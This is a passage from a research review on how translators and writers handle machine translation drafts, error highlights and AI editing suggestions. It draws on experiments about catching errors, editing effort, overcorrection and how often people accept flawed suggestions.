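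Each translator edited two texts in each of four conditions, and the researchers rotated the texts so that every text appeared in every condition. Because every translator worked in all four conditions, a heavy editor affects them all alike, which avoids the main weakness of the Italian and Dutch comparison. One condition was ordinary post-editing. In another, xCOMET supplied the highlights. In a third, the highlights marked every place where xTower, a language model that corrects translations, would have changed the wording. The last condition also showed xTower's wording in a small box when the translator moved the mouse over a highlight, and one click inserted it.

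| Condition | Planted errors fixed | Number this implies, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain post-editing | 62.5% | 20 |
| xCOMET highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights with suggestions | 84.4% | 27 |

The counts in the last column differ from those in the paper, which gives 80, 125, 125 and 121, each out of 128. Only the first of these matches the percentage beside it (62.5%). Eight translators with four planted errors each make 32 chances per condition, and 128 is the total for all four conditions together. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 32, so they are very probably right.

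In plain post-editing, experienced professionals left 12 of 32 serious errors in the text. They had no time limit, were paid at the higher end of Dutch rates, and knew the researchers were recording their screens, although their instructions told them not to spend too long polishing the wording or looking things up. Their baseline correction rate of 62.5% is well above the 44% in the earlier experiment, but almost the same as the 61% that translators there achieved on errors other than acronyms.

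Highlights cut the misses from 12 to three. Adding a suggestion didn't reduce them further. The two extra misses in that condition could easily be chance, or they might have occurred because xTower, on its own, had failed to mark six of the 16 planted errors and so had no correction for those.

None of the aids made the translators faster on average or raised the overall quality of their texts, as scored by one experienced translator. With eight participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Sarti and colleagues also found no type of highlight that consistently sped translators up, and little difference in overall quality scores. In their study, faster translators improved the drafts no less than slower ones did, so speed alone is poor evidence that a translator is accepting errors.

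Translators could fix many more serious errors without any rise in the quality score because the score averages over many sentences, and restoring a missing "not" improves only one of them. A client who monitors average quality could easily miss a change in how many dangerous errors get through.

The same grading shows that the translators removed most major errors but left most minor ones. In the news texts, major errors fell from 0.62 per sentence in the raw drafts to 0.10 in the edited versions, while minor errors barely changed, from 1.14 to 1.13. The contrast was smaller in the biomedical texts, where major errors fell from 0.39 to 0.12 and minor ones from 0.76 to 0.56. The brief asked for the fewest edits that would make the text correct and publishable, so leaving some minor flaws was partly what the translators had agreed to do.

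### Which suggestions the translators accepted

On average, the translators inserted 49% of xTower's suggestions, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. Many of the suggestions were matters of taste, so these rates don't show that half the suggestions were wrong or that the translator at 77% was careless. For "How to find out if you're flying on a Boeing?", the Dutch draft had *ontdekken* ("discover") and xTower proposed *erachter komen* ("find out"). The proposal is a little more natural, but the draft was understandable, and a translator told to make minimal edits could reasonably leave it alone.

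Van Tellingen and colleagues did not grade the suggestions one by one, so the acceptance rates do not show which translators had better judgement. If half of the suggestions fixed real errors and half merely offered another wording, the ideal acceptance rate under a strict reading of the brief would be 50%. The translator who accepted 27% would then have rejected some necessary corrections, and the one who accepted 77% would have made some needless changes. With a different mix of suggestions, either rate could have been exactly right.

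Grading the suggestions would have been difficult, because professionals disagree about what counts as an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares repeated rounds of error marking by human annotators using F1, which combines the share of one annotator's errors that the other also marked with the share of the other's marks that the first confirmed. A score of 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Between any pair of annotators, human or machine, F1 was at most 0.36 for any category of error and at most 0.18 for which sentences had no errors. So when a translator rejects a suggestion that an expert grader calls right, the translator may only have a different view of good Dutch. Planted errors avoid this problem, but they cover only mistakes that are beyond dispute.

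The translators accepted 37% of the suggestions in the news texts and 60% in the biomedical texts, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, the translators accepted a smaller share of suggestions in the news texts even though those drafts contained more errors. Van Tellingen and colleagues think xTower's suggestions may have been less suited to the varied, idiomatic language of news.

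The program counted a suggestion as accepted only if the translator clicked on it. If a translator read a suggestion, saw what was wrong with the draft and typed a different correction, the log would record the suggestion as rejected. Seven of the eight translators said that the suggestions had influenced their choices. The 49% therefore measures how often translators used xTower's exact words, and xTower probably influenced their editing more widely.

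Software could in principle make fewer suggestions that are only a matter of taste. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes an automatic post-editing system in which the first step lists errors and the second may correct only those. If the list is empty, the second step must return the translation unchanged. In a competition between such systems, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie and colleagues (2025) found that keeping edits to a minimum was difficult even for software that had information about the translation's quality. A two-step system also has a drawback for the editor, because an error that the first step overlooks will be neither flagged nor given a proposed correction.

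### Errors that the software misses

In the second experiment, translators fixed 90.6% of the serious errors that were highlighted. That rate doesn't show how they would do with the software's own highlights, because xCOMET marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower marked 10. Van Tellingen and colleagues added the missing highlights by hand to test whether highlights help people spot critical errors. This suits their question, but it leaves out errors the software hasn't marked, which are where over-reliance on a highlighting tool would do harm.

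Real errors are probably harder for software to find than planted ones. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested xCOMET and an error detector based on GPT-4o against errors that people had marked in translations. The two systems found 36% to 49% of the errors marked under one procedure and 33% to 44% of those marked by highly skilled professionals under another. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement about what an error is, since the people working under the first procedure found only 52% of what the skilled professionals found. Still, an editor who assumes that text is safe because the software left it unmarked would miss many errors.

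How much harm this does depends on how carefully people read the unmarked text. The table below assumes that they fix 90.6% of highlighted errors, as in the experiment, and shows the share of all errors they would fix under two assumptions about the unhighlighted ones. The last column gives the fix rate for unhighlighted errors at which highlights would bring no benefit over plain post-editing.

| Errors highlighted | Fixed overall if editors find 62.5% of the unmarked errors | Fixed overall if they find half as many | Rate on unmarked errors at which the gain disappears |
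|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (xCOMET on the planted errors) | 82% | 72% | About 1% |
| 40% | 74% | 55% | 44% |

When the software marks 69% of the errors, highlights help almost regardless of what editors do with the unmarked text. When it marks 40%, editors who become only half as careful with unmarked text catch 55% of the errors, compared with 62.5% without the tool. All errors count equally in these percentages. If the software tends to miss reversed meanings and catch clumsy phrases, the result is worse than the percentages indicate.

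The first experiment offers a little evidence on what editors do, because Sarti and colleagues left the supervised highlights as xCOMET had produced them. Six of the 13 planted errors had these highlights in both languages. Translators without highlights edited 61% of those six, and translators with them edited 78%. Three other errors had no supervised highlight in either language, and translators edited 39% of those without highlights and 36% with them. So the benefit came where xCOMET had flagged something, and there was hardly any sign of harm on the errors it missed.

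One of those three unmarked errors, a passage the researchers had added to the translation with no counterpart in the source, looks more troubling by itself. All six translators without highlights dealt with it, but only three of the six with supervised highlights did, which is the pattern omission errors would produce. But more translators with supervised highlights than without dealt with the other two, both wrong acronyms, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Neither experiment ran a proper test, which would plant many errors, highlight a random half of them and compare how people did on the other half with how they did with no highlights at all.

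Visible mistakes by the software may limit over-reliance. Some translators told Sarti and colleagues that they had disregarded the highlights and checked each sentence because the software missed errors. Over-reliance might therefore become a bigger problem as highlights improve, since editors would have fewer reasons to doubt the unmarked text. According to van Tellingen and colleagues, Shenoy and others argued in 2021 that quality estimation would need an F1 score of at least 80% to support post-editors. Quality estimation may not be able to reach that score for ordinary errors if human annotators agree with one another as little as they seem to, although the scores for agreement and quality estimation don't measure quite the same thing.

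### What the translators said about the highlights

In both experiments, most participants thought highlights had not helped them find errors. Sarti and colleagues asked the 18 people who had worked with highlights whether the highlights had helped them identify errors they would otherwise have missed. Fourteen disagreed, one was neutral and three agreed. All three were slower Italian editors, one from each highlight group. Only one of the 18 agreed that the highlights had influenced their editing choices. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

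The eight translators in the second experiment worked both with and without highlights. Five of them felt that highlights made no difference to finding errors, but the group as a whole missed four times as many planted errors without them.

This gap isn't very surprising. Translators notice every false highlight and find it annoying, and most highlights didn't lead to a change. In the second experiment, translators edited about half of the highlights (48% of xCOMET's and 53% of xTower's). When a highlight leads to a real error, finding it may feel like ordinary reading, and translators never learn which errors they would have missed without the highlights. Their complaints about distraction can be entirely accurate and still be weak evidence of how many errors the highlights helped to catch. Translators may also have been right about most of their work and wrong only about the rare, serious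 errors, where the measured benefit lay.

By contrast, the translators overestimated how much suggested corrections helped them. Seven of the eight said the suggestions helped them detect errors, and seven said the suggestions improved the final quality, with one putting the improvement at 60 to 70% or more. Six thought they worked faster. But measured speed and overall quality were no better than in plain post-editing, and the translators fixed slightly fewer planted errors with suggestions than with highlights alone.

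Translators' ratings of the highlights didn't follow measured accuracy either. Without knowing which was which, translators rated xTower's highlights more accurate than xCOMET's, at 3.5 against 2.75 on a five-point scale. Yet xCOMET's better matched the places translators had changed in plain post-editing. Perhaps xTower's highlights were easier to understand, since xCOMET sometimes marked a single character or part of a word.

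Five of the eight translators also felt more confident in their choices when they had suggestions, and some described the suggestions as a backup or a sparring partner. False alarms seemed to bother them less too. A mistaken highlight alone made some of them doubt their own knowledge, particularly on unfamiliar news topics, but they could treat one with a proposed wording as somebody else's stylistic preference. That makes suggestions more pleasant to work with and may prevent needless edits.

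## Editing effort when the machine draft gets better or worse

Editors who work to a fixed standard have to do more work on a bad draft than on a good one, and their finished texts should be about equally good. Editors who put in a fixed amount of work will leave more errors in the bad draft. Researchers can test which description fits better by giving editors drafts of different quality and measuring both their effort and the quality of the finished texts.

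### Nine Spanish systems and thirteen Czech ones

For *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), Sanchez-Torron and Koehn built nine English–Spanish statistical translation systems, a type that neural networks have since replaced. They halved the training data from one system to the next, from 14.7 million sentences down to 57,000. Nine professional translators then edited four news texts of about 650 words each, aiming for human-like quality. Each translator edited every sentence once and saw roughly equal amounts of output from each system, so a slow or careless translator affected all nine systems alike.

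The table shows three of the systems. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Edited sentences needed 95 points out of 100 to pass, a threshold common in industry documents.

| | System 1 (most training data) | System 6 | System 9 (least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the draft | 30.4 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| Editing time per word | 4.06 seconds | 4.36 seconds | 5.03 seconds |
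| Edits per 100 words (HTER) | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| Edited sentences below the pass mark | 11% | 7% | 24% |
| Major errors left per 1,000 words | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

Translators worked harder on worse drafts. Each BLEU point lost added about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%, to editing time. Translators spent 24% more time and made 23% more edits on the worst system's output than on the best system's, but their final text still had nearly three times as many major errors.

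Sanchez-Torron and Koehn conclude that worse machine output leads to worse finished translations, but this rests mostly on system 9, the last of the nine they tested. Among the other eight, final quality had no clear relation to draft quality, and the best finished text came from system 6. The only statistically reliable difference in pass rates was between systems 6 and 9. The translators may have edited to the same standard until draft quality fell below some level, after which extra effort no longer made up for the worse draft.

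Of the nine translators, the two with a post-editing certificate made the fewest edits. They also had two of the three highest shares of sentences below the pass mark, at 18% and 20%. The differences in final quality between translators weren't statistically significant, but this pattern is what one would expect if certification teaches people to leave more of the draft alone.

Results were different for neural systems. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) used 13 neural engines, with BLEU scores from 25 to 38, to translate 99 English passages into Czech. The passages came from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals edited the drafts to a publishable standard, and 17 others revised the results. The study also included an existing human translation, without identifying it, and left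 some documents blank to be translated from scratch.

Drafts from better engines needed fewer changes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between draft and edited text rose from 0.65 for the weakest engine to 0.80 for the strongest. Editing time did not consistently fall as engine quality rose. Editing took 5.1 seconds per word with the weakest engine and 8.0 with one of the strongest, while translating from scratch took 6.0. The revisers' ratings of the remaining errors were not significantly related to engine quality either.

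Taken at face value, the results suggest that these editors brought every draft to the same standard, making more changes to weaker drafts and leaving no more errors in them. But the study could easily have missed an effect. Only one person edited each engine's version of a document, so an engine's drafts could seem slow to edit because a slow editor happened to get them. Most of the engines were also close in quality.

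Zouhar and colleagues also gave the revisers one strong engine's raw output. The revisers rated its errors as more severe than those in any other text, at 0.83 on average on a scale where 3 is critical. The same engine's output scored 0.28 after post-editing, so post-editing had removed most of the problems. Yet the revisers changed the raw output much less than the post-editors had, leaving its similarity to the original at 0.92 instead of 0.80. Their instructions were to fix only true errors, and they may also have assumed that someone had already edited the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because they changed the unedited human translation more (0.87).

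### When the editor doesn't know the subject

A comparison by Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, suggests that both descriptions of editors can be right, for different people. They used DeepL, Systran and eTranslation to translate English abstracts about language technology into French. Sixteen specialists in the field edited the drafts, mostly of their own papers. Four people from a translation programme also edited drafts. Minder et al. refer to these four as translators, although some may have been students or lecturers.

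DeepL's drafts were the best and eTranslation's the worst. The specialists made 14 edits per 100 words on DeepL's drafts and 24 on eTranslation's, while the translators made 7 and 11. Minder and colleagues graded 24 texts that both groups had edited. The specialists' versions were about as good whichever engine had produced the draft, but the translators' versions were worse when the engine was worse. The translators left 37% of the machine's errors untouched and the specialists 19%.

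This doesn't mean the translators had lower standards. Many of the errors were wrong technical terms, which are hard to notice without knowing the right ones. The specialists had written the papers and would be publishing them under their own names. With only four translators, individual differences also matter a great deal, and one edited text contained all the errors that the graders classed as critical. But the finished text alone doesn't show whether an editor missed the errors or didn't care about them.

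Minder and colleagues scored each engine by how closely its drafts matched the edited versions, so missed errors also made the engines look better, as they did in Snover and colleagues' data. On a scale from 0 to 1, eTranslation scored 0.68 against the specialists' versions and 0.86 against the translators'.

### Fewer errors, a larger share of them missed

As machine drafts improve, their remaining errors may become harder to find. In 2019, Yamada tested this with students by repeating a 2014 experiment with the same source text but a neural draft from Google instead of the older statistical one. The students made fewer edits, with no significant difference in mental effort. They corrected a smaller share of the draft's errors, but their finished texts still had fewer errors because the neural draft was better to begin with.

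In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate a 594-word British editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure and for natural French without calques, which are phrases translated word for word from English. Twelve master's students with little post-editing training each edited one version, six per version, and two experienced translators graded every change.

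| | Plain draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Share of errors the students didn't touch | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share they corrected successfully | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Errors not fully corrected, per student (calculated) | About 21.5 | About 20 |

The idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the plain draft and ended with about one fewer. Its errors may also have been worse, since the graders considered some of them more serious than the plain draft's. For example, the editorial described a war that "has horrified European populations", but the idiomatic draft omitted Europe and had the war shocking *les opinions publiques*, "public opinion". Three of the six students didn't restore the reference to Europe. The French phrase reads well, and nothing in it suggests that a word is missing.

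Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students may have trusted the fluent text too much, or found the freer sentences harder to compare with the English. They may also have become less vigilant because there was so little to fix, which is the danger Young and Stanton see in a light workload. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and with six people per group, the second group may just have been less careful. But the result agrees with Yamada's, and both fit the idea that clumsy wording prompts editors to check the source.

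Prompting the model for elegant prose saves the editor work on style but may make errors of meaning harder to notice. A plainer draft could therefore be safer to edit, at least for students. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with experienced professionals.

### How much of the machine's wording survives

The idiomatic French draft also had a more varied vocabulary than the plain one, and nearly all of that difference remained after editing. Scourneau and De Faria Pires measured vocabulary by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. The ratio was 0.506 in the plain draft and 0.534 in the idiomatic one. After students edited the drafts, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530.

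For sentence structure, however, editing narrowed the gap between the two drafts. One measure compares the grammatical trees of the source and the translation, and higher values mean freer structures. The plain draft scored 0.437 and the idiomatic one 0.494. After editing, the averages were 0.462 and 0.477, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that English and French grammar are similar enough to limit how far a translation can move from the original. But that limit wouldn't explain why the idiomatic draft moved slightly back towards the English. With so few texts, a smaller difference could also go undetected.

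Structure may converge because editors can spot an awkwardly literal structure in a single sentence, but must read across a page to notice that the vocabulary is narrow and repetitive. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human post-editors were more likely to revise literal passages than freer ones, but the correlation was only 0.03, so literalness explains very little of what they chose to change.

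A machine draft might also influence the people who correct it. At the European Commission's translation service, a second translator revises the post-editor's work. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, examined German texts that had gone through both stages. If the post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Vardaro and colleagues take this as a sign of priming, in which reading one wording makes similar wordings come to mind more easily. In their view, the post-editor replaces a wrong term with something too close to it, which the reviser then has to fix.

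Another explanation is that some sentences are hard to translate. A post-editor may well struggle with the same terms the machine gets wrong, and the reviser's corrections would then fall in the same places without any priming. One could test this by having another person translate those sentences without seeing the machine's version, then checking whether revisers still correct them. If priming is the cause, a second reader who hasn't seen the raw draft has an advantage over the first, whereas if difficulty is the cause, the second reader needs to know the subject better.

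### What eye trackers and clocks can tell

Finished texts don't show whether an editor overlooked an error or saw it and let it stand, but eye movements might. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, describe an experiment in which 30 of the Commission's language professionals edited 100 machine-translated sentences while software logged their gaze and typing. It compares sentences containing known types of error with error-free ones, and separates the first glance at a word from later rereading. An editor who keeps looking back at a wrong term but leaves it in has probably noticed something, while one who reads past it at normal speed probably hasn't.

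Eye tracking has been less successful at distinguishing experts from beginners. In *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund (2024) recorded people editing a 191-word newspaper article machine-translated from English into Spanish. Some edited a neural draft and others a statistical one. The usable data came from 18 professionals, with a median of 16.5 years' translation experience, and 20 students whose only experience of post-editing was a short training course. Neither editing time nor the length of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) differed significantly between professionals and students or between neural and statistical drafts, although fixations were somewhat shorter with the neural draft in both groups.

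A study of one short text and fewer than 40 people can't rule out a real difference in effort. Even if the effort was equal, the editors may have spent it on different things. One editor might compare each sentence with the source while another spends the same ten minutes polishing the Spanish. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 study by Volkart and others in which students who weren't required to read the source before editing almost ignored it. The share of time spent on the source is probably more useful than total effort for studying over-reliance.

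Companies rarely have eye trackers, but their software logs working time. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed a translation company's records covering 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. Post-editing was 66% faster than human translation on average. The middle half of jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words per hour for post-editing and 330 to 820 for translation.

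The results varied widely between language pairs. Post-editing was 130% faster than translation from English into French and 7% slower from English into Swedish. From English into Polish it was 18% faster, but only because of a small number of extremely fast jobs. In the other 89% of Polish jobs, it was 4% slower. At least one of the extreme jobs was almost certainly a recording error, since the log recorded a translator post-editing 9,721 words in an hour while changing about a fifth of the text.

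The company's managers also chose post-editing where they thought it suited the text and the client, rather than assigning jobs at random, so some of the extra speed may come from easier texts. The software discarded any pause of more than two minutes, including time spent looking something up. If post-editors do less research, discarding these pauses understates their speed advantage, and the errors that research would have caught stay in the text.

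The most interesting finding on over-reliance is that second readers revised post-edited texts 38% faster than human translations, although the company applied the same quality standard and paid the same rate for both. Terribile suggests that some revisers may regard post-editing as inferior work and check it less accurately, or that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier. The records are consistent with all three explanations, but only the first would be a failure of checking, since better or easier texts would need less of it.

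Speed alone cannot prove that a reviser skipped the source. A quarter of the revision jobs on post-edited text went faster than 5,540 words per hour. At exactly that speed, a reviser who read both the source and the translation would cover about 185 words a minute, slightly below the ordinary reading speeds of 200 to 330 that Terribile cites. The reviser could therefore have read everything, but with little time to question the translation.

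The amount of editing is a poor measure of how long post-editing takes. In Terribile's data, post-editors who changed more of the machine's output tended to work more slowly, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.37). It weakened to −0.19 when the count included edits to stored human translations, which the software also offered. Speed isn't a reliable guide to quality. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found no association between how long their nine translators took and how good their texts were, and the two fastest were also among the most experienced.

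### Changing what was already right

Editors can also overcorrect. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (2026), Mihalache and Varela Salinas had twenty Spanish undergraduates use ChatGPT to translate a 127-word German news item about inflation and then edit the result. They classified 132 cases in which ChatGPT had made an error or a student had changed something that was right.

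ChatGPT's drafts contained 67 errors. The students corrected 37, left 23 as they were and replaced seven with different errors. They were worst at verb tenses, correcting three wrong ones and leaving nine. German uses its perfect tense where Spanish requires one of two past tenses, depending on the period the article refers to. Both are grammatical, so reading the Spanish alone may not reveal the mistake. The students did better with technical terms, correcting ten and leaving seven.

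The students also changed 65 passages that were already correct. Of the new versions, 37 were equally acceptable and 28 were wrong. The finished texts therefore contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than the drafts. If the students had left those 65 passages alone, the texts would have contained 30 errors.

These counts come from 12 of the 20 students. The other eight had no recorded cases, not even a corrected error. That would mean ChatGPT gave them drafts with nothing to fix, which is hard to believe when everyone used the same text and prompt. The students' German was also closer to intermediate than to the upper-intermediate level their degree aims for, so some of the new errors may come from misreading the source.

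Minder and colleagues recorded the same kinds of change, which gives some idea of whether overcorrection is mainly a beginner's problem.

| | Students with ChatGPT drafts | Specialists in language technology | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 37 of 67 (55%) | 255 of 353 (72%) | 194 of 358 (54%) |
| Right passages changed harmlessly | 37 | 99 | 49 |
| Right passages made wrong | 28 | 33 | 26 |
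| Machine errors corrected for each new one | 1.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The translators caught about the same share of machine errors as the students but did far less damage to the rest of the text. For the translators, missed errors were a much larger problem than that damage. The specialists changed the most passages that needed no change and still produced the best texts, so heavy editing isn't necessarily bad. Since many were editing their own papers, some of those changes probably replaced the machine's wording with what they would have written themselves. The two studies used different languages, texts and graders, so small differences in the table mean little.

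The post-editors in Zouhar and colleagues' study also edited the human translation, without knowing that a person had written it, and their versions had a similarity of 0.90 to that translation. Some of those edits must have fixed real flaws, but professionals probably make some changes to any text they are given. Such changes take time even when they are harmless, and counting every edit as evidence of careful checking would overstate how much checking took place.

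Handing the editing to a language model doesn't solve this. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis*, human post-editors changed 52.2% of the segments in a draft, while the language models in the study overwrote 87% to 99% of the segments in human drafts. The models also tended to leave literal passages alone and rewrite the freer ones. Whoever approves the result then has to pick out the necessary changes from edits to almost every sentence.

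Pay can encourage overcorrection too. Some translation companies set post-editors' pay by edit distance, the share of characters changed. In an article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, Terribile asks them to stop, partly because this practice may lead people to over-edit on purpose. An editor paid this way earns less for reading a good sentence carefully and leaving it alone than for fixing a bad one, even though both may take the same time.

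## Whether editors accept good corrections more often than bad ones

Very few studies of writing record both what people decided about each proposed correction and whether the correction was right. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), research on over-reliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, which are much easier to score than a revised paragraph.

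### Four sound suggestions and four flawed ones

The most direct test is in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students on a data science course at a US university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth proposed a structure that didn't suit the genre. The screen displayed a warning that AI can make mistakes.

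One group of 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accept or reject only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination (calculated) | 16 points | 45 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

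Without written reasons, students accepted good suggestions only slightly more often than bad ones. This was partly because 20 of the 65 students accepted everything. Half of those 20 took 53 seconds or less, under seven seconds per suggestion. The other 45 students accepted about 73% of the good suggestions and 49% of the bad ones.

Students who had to give reasons were much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, whereas the people judging car prices had mostly become less willing to overrule the AI. Writing a reason also takes time and may hint that the suggestions are flawed, and Tao and colleagues can't fully separate these effects.

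Some students rejected the invented theory for reasons unrelated to whether it was real. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem with it. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. They would presumably have rejected a real theory on the same grounds, and might have accepted an invented one that supported their argument.

The activity was ungraded and half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so these acceptance rates don't apply to ordinary work. The mix of suggestions also affects which group looks more careful. In the experiment, students accepted 73% of all suggestions when they gave no reasons and about 64% when they did. If only one suggestion in ten had been flawed and the students had behaved the same way, the rates would have been 79.4% and 81.5%, so the group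 with better judgement would have had the higher acceptance rate.

### An acceptance rate without grades

In *Navigating AI feedback in translation training*, Chen and Lou (2026) had 78 students at two Chinese universities translate six short texts into English. ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model when the study took place in May 2025, then commented on each sentence. The students were asked whether its evaluation and suggestions helped improve their translation, and they answered yes or no and explained why. Chen and Lou count a yes as acceptance and report an average rate of 68.2%. No student accepted or rejected everything.

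A student could say yes without using the proposed wording, and some who said no still rewrote the sentence because the comment had made them look at it again. The figure is also uncertain, because the rates for the six texts average 65.2%, while the rates by course grade, weighted by the number of students, average 64.5%.

Acceptance was highest for the technical text (82.1%), the news report (79.5%) and the academic abstract (75.8%). It was much lower for the legal clause (54.2%), the tourism brochure (50.8%) and the literary excerpt (48.6%). Students nearly always accepted corrections of plain errors, such as a missing plural or a wrong date. They also liked more idiomatic wording, such as "capture public attention" in place of a literal "enter the eyes of the public". They rejected changes that lost a cultural reference, flattened a deliberate style or made no real difference, such as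 turning "according to statistics" into "according to the statistics".

Some students accepted suggestions because they doubted their own version. One student, who had guessed at an idiom, thought ChatGPT "probably knows better than me". This was especially common in the literary and tourism texts, which had the lowest acceptance rates. So even when students accept few suggestions, they may have no way to check many of the ones they accept.

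Students with better grades accepted fewer suggestions. Among undergraduates, the acceptance rate was 52.3% for those with an A and 78.1% for those with a B, and among postgraduates it was 45.7% and 72.9%. Chen and Lou take this as a sign that the better students evaluated suggestions more critically, but they also note that these students made fewer clear errors, so more of the suggestions they received were about style. Even a student with perfect judgement would accept fewer suggestions on a good translation than on a bad one. The better students were also far more sceptical of AI (a correlation of −0.82 between proficiency and a favourable attitude), which makes it hard to separate the effect of skill from that of attitude.

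Chen and Lou acknowledge that no independent expert graded the suggestions, so the students' 68.2% acceptance rate is not evidence of over-reliance. If 68.2% of the suggestions were right, the students could have accepted exactly those and made no mistakes. If half were right, they accepted at least 18 wrong suggestions in every 100, and if 90% were right, they rejected at least 22 good ones. The 49% acceptance rate among professional Dutch translators is just as hard to interpret.

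### Graded corrections without decisions

A University of Michigan comparison has the opposite gap, because it grades the corrections but nobody had to accept or reject them. August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, took eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers. They compared edits by a professional copy-editor, the free version of Grammarly and the university's own version of GPT-4o, as of October 2024. They then judged whether each change to readability, flow or style had helped.

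| Readability changes | AI | Human editor | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 83 | 21 | 5 |
| Better | 51 (61%) | 19 (90%) | 2 |
| Neutral | 20 (24%) | 1 | 3 |
| Worse | 12 (14%) | 1 | 0 |

An author who accepted all of the AI's readability changes would get 51 improvements, 12 harmful changes and 20 changes that made no difference. August and colleagues separately counted ten pieces of key information that the AI removed from one paper, including citations and a reference to a table. Adding these gives 22 harmful changes, or one for every 2.3 improvements, compared with one for every 19 from the human editor.

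Accepting every AI suggestion still brings in more improvements than the human editor made, but a lost citation can do more harm than several clumsy phrases. The copy-editor also flagged seven unclear passages for the author to explain. The AI flagged none, although its instructions were to leave unclear text unchanged and flag it. If the AI guesses at the meaning and the author accepts the guess, the paper may end up with a sentence that is clear but wrong.

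An author with perfect judgement could accept from 61% to 86% of the AI's 83 changes, depending on how many of the neutral ones they accepted. An author who accepted good and bad changes at the same rates as Tao and colleagues' students would accept about 41 improvements and eight harmful changes. Those figures would be about 44 and five at the rates of the students who wrote reasons. This is only an illustration, because the students were judging a different kind of suggestion.

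Authors also need to see the changes to accept them selectively. The AI returned its text without marking the changes, and producing a version with tracked changes took the researchers about half an hour per paper. An author who skips that step accepts everything by default, including the missing citations.

The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been biased because the editor they were judging came from their own training programme. The editor had also read the whole paper, while the AI saw one paragraph at a time. Newer models may well do better.

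Grading only the changes that a tool proposes also leaves out the errors it misses. August and colleagues cite a study by Lechien and others in which ChatGPT-4 corrected 86 of the 171 errors that a human editor had identified, 84% of them (about 72) appropriately. An author who accepted every change and made no other corrections would leave about 99 errors in the text, which the acceptance rate would not reflect.

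Authors may also find it hard to judge changes to their own prose. In *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* (2023), Lingard and six scholars who were not native English speakers tested ChatGPT as a language editor. Many of them noticed that it seemed to "fancy up" their writing but weren't always sure that this was an improvement.

### What professionals change in AI prose

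Two collections of edits from the GPT-4o era show what professionals do when asked to improve AI text. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 trained creative writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of AI-written fiction and creative non-fiction. Their most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and cliché (17%). About three-quarters of the edits replaced text, and most of the rest deleted it.

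The writers edited more when they thought less of the text. Paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10 received 10.2 edits on average, and those they rated 10 received 2.4. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had writers rank different versions of paragraphs they hadn't worked on, without knowing who or what had edited them. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited AI version last 60% of the time. The edits therefore improved the paragraphs overall, but rankings of whole paragraphs can't be used to tell which edits helped.

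Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others made 6.0 and 6.3. On average, only a little over half of the text that one writer marked for change was also marked by another. The AI had described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", and another cut the phrase. An editor who kept it would have corrected too little by those two writers' standards, but might simply like the phrase.

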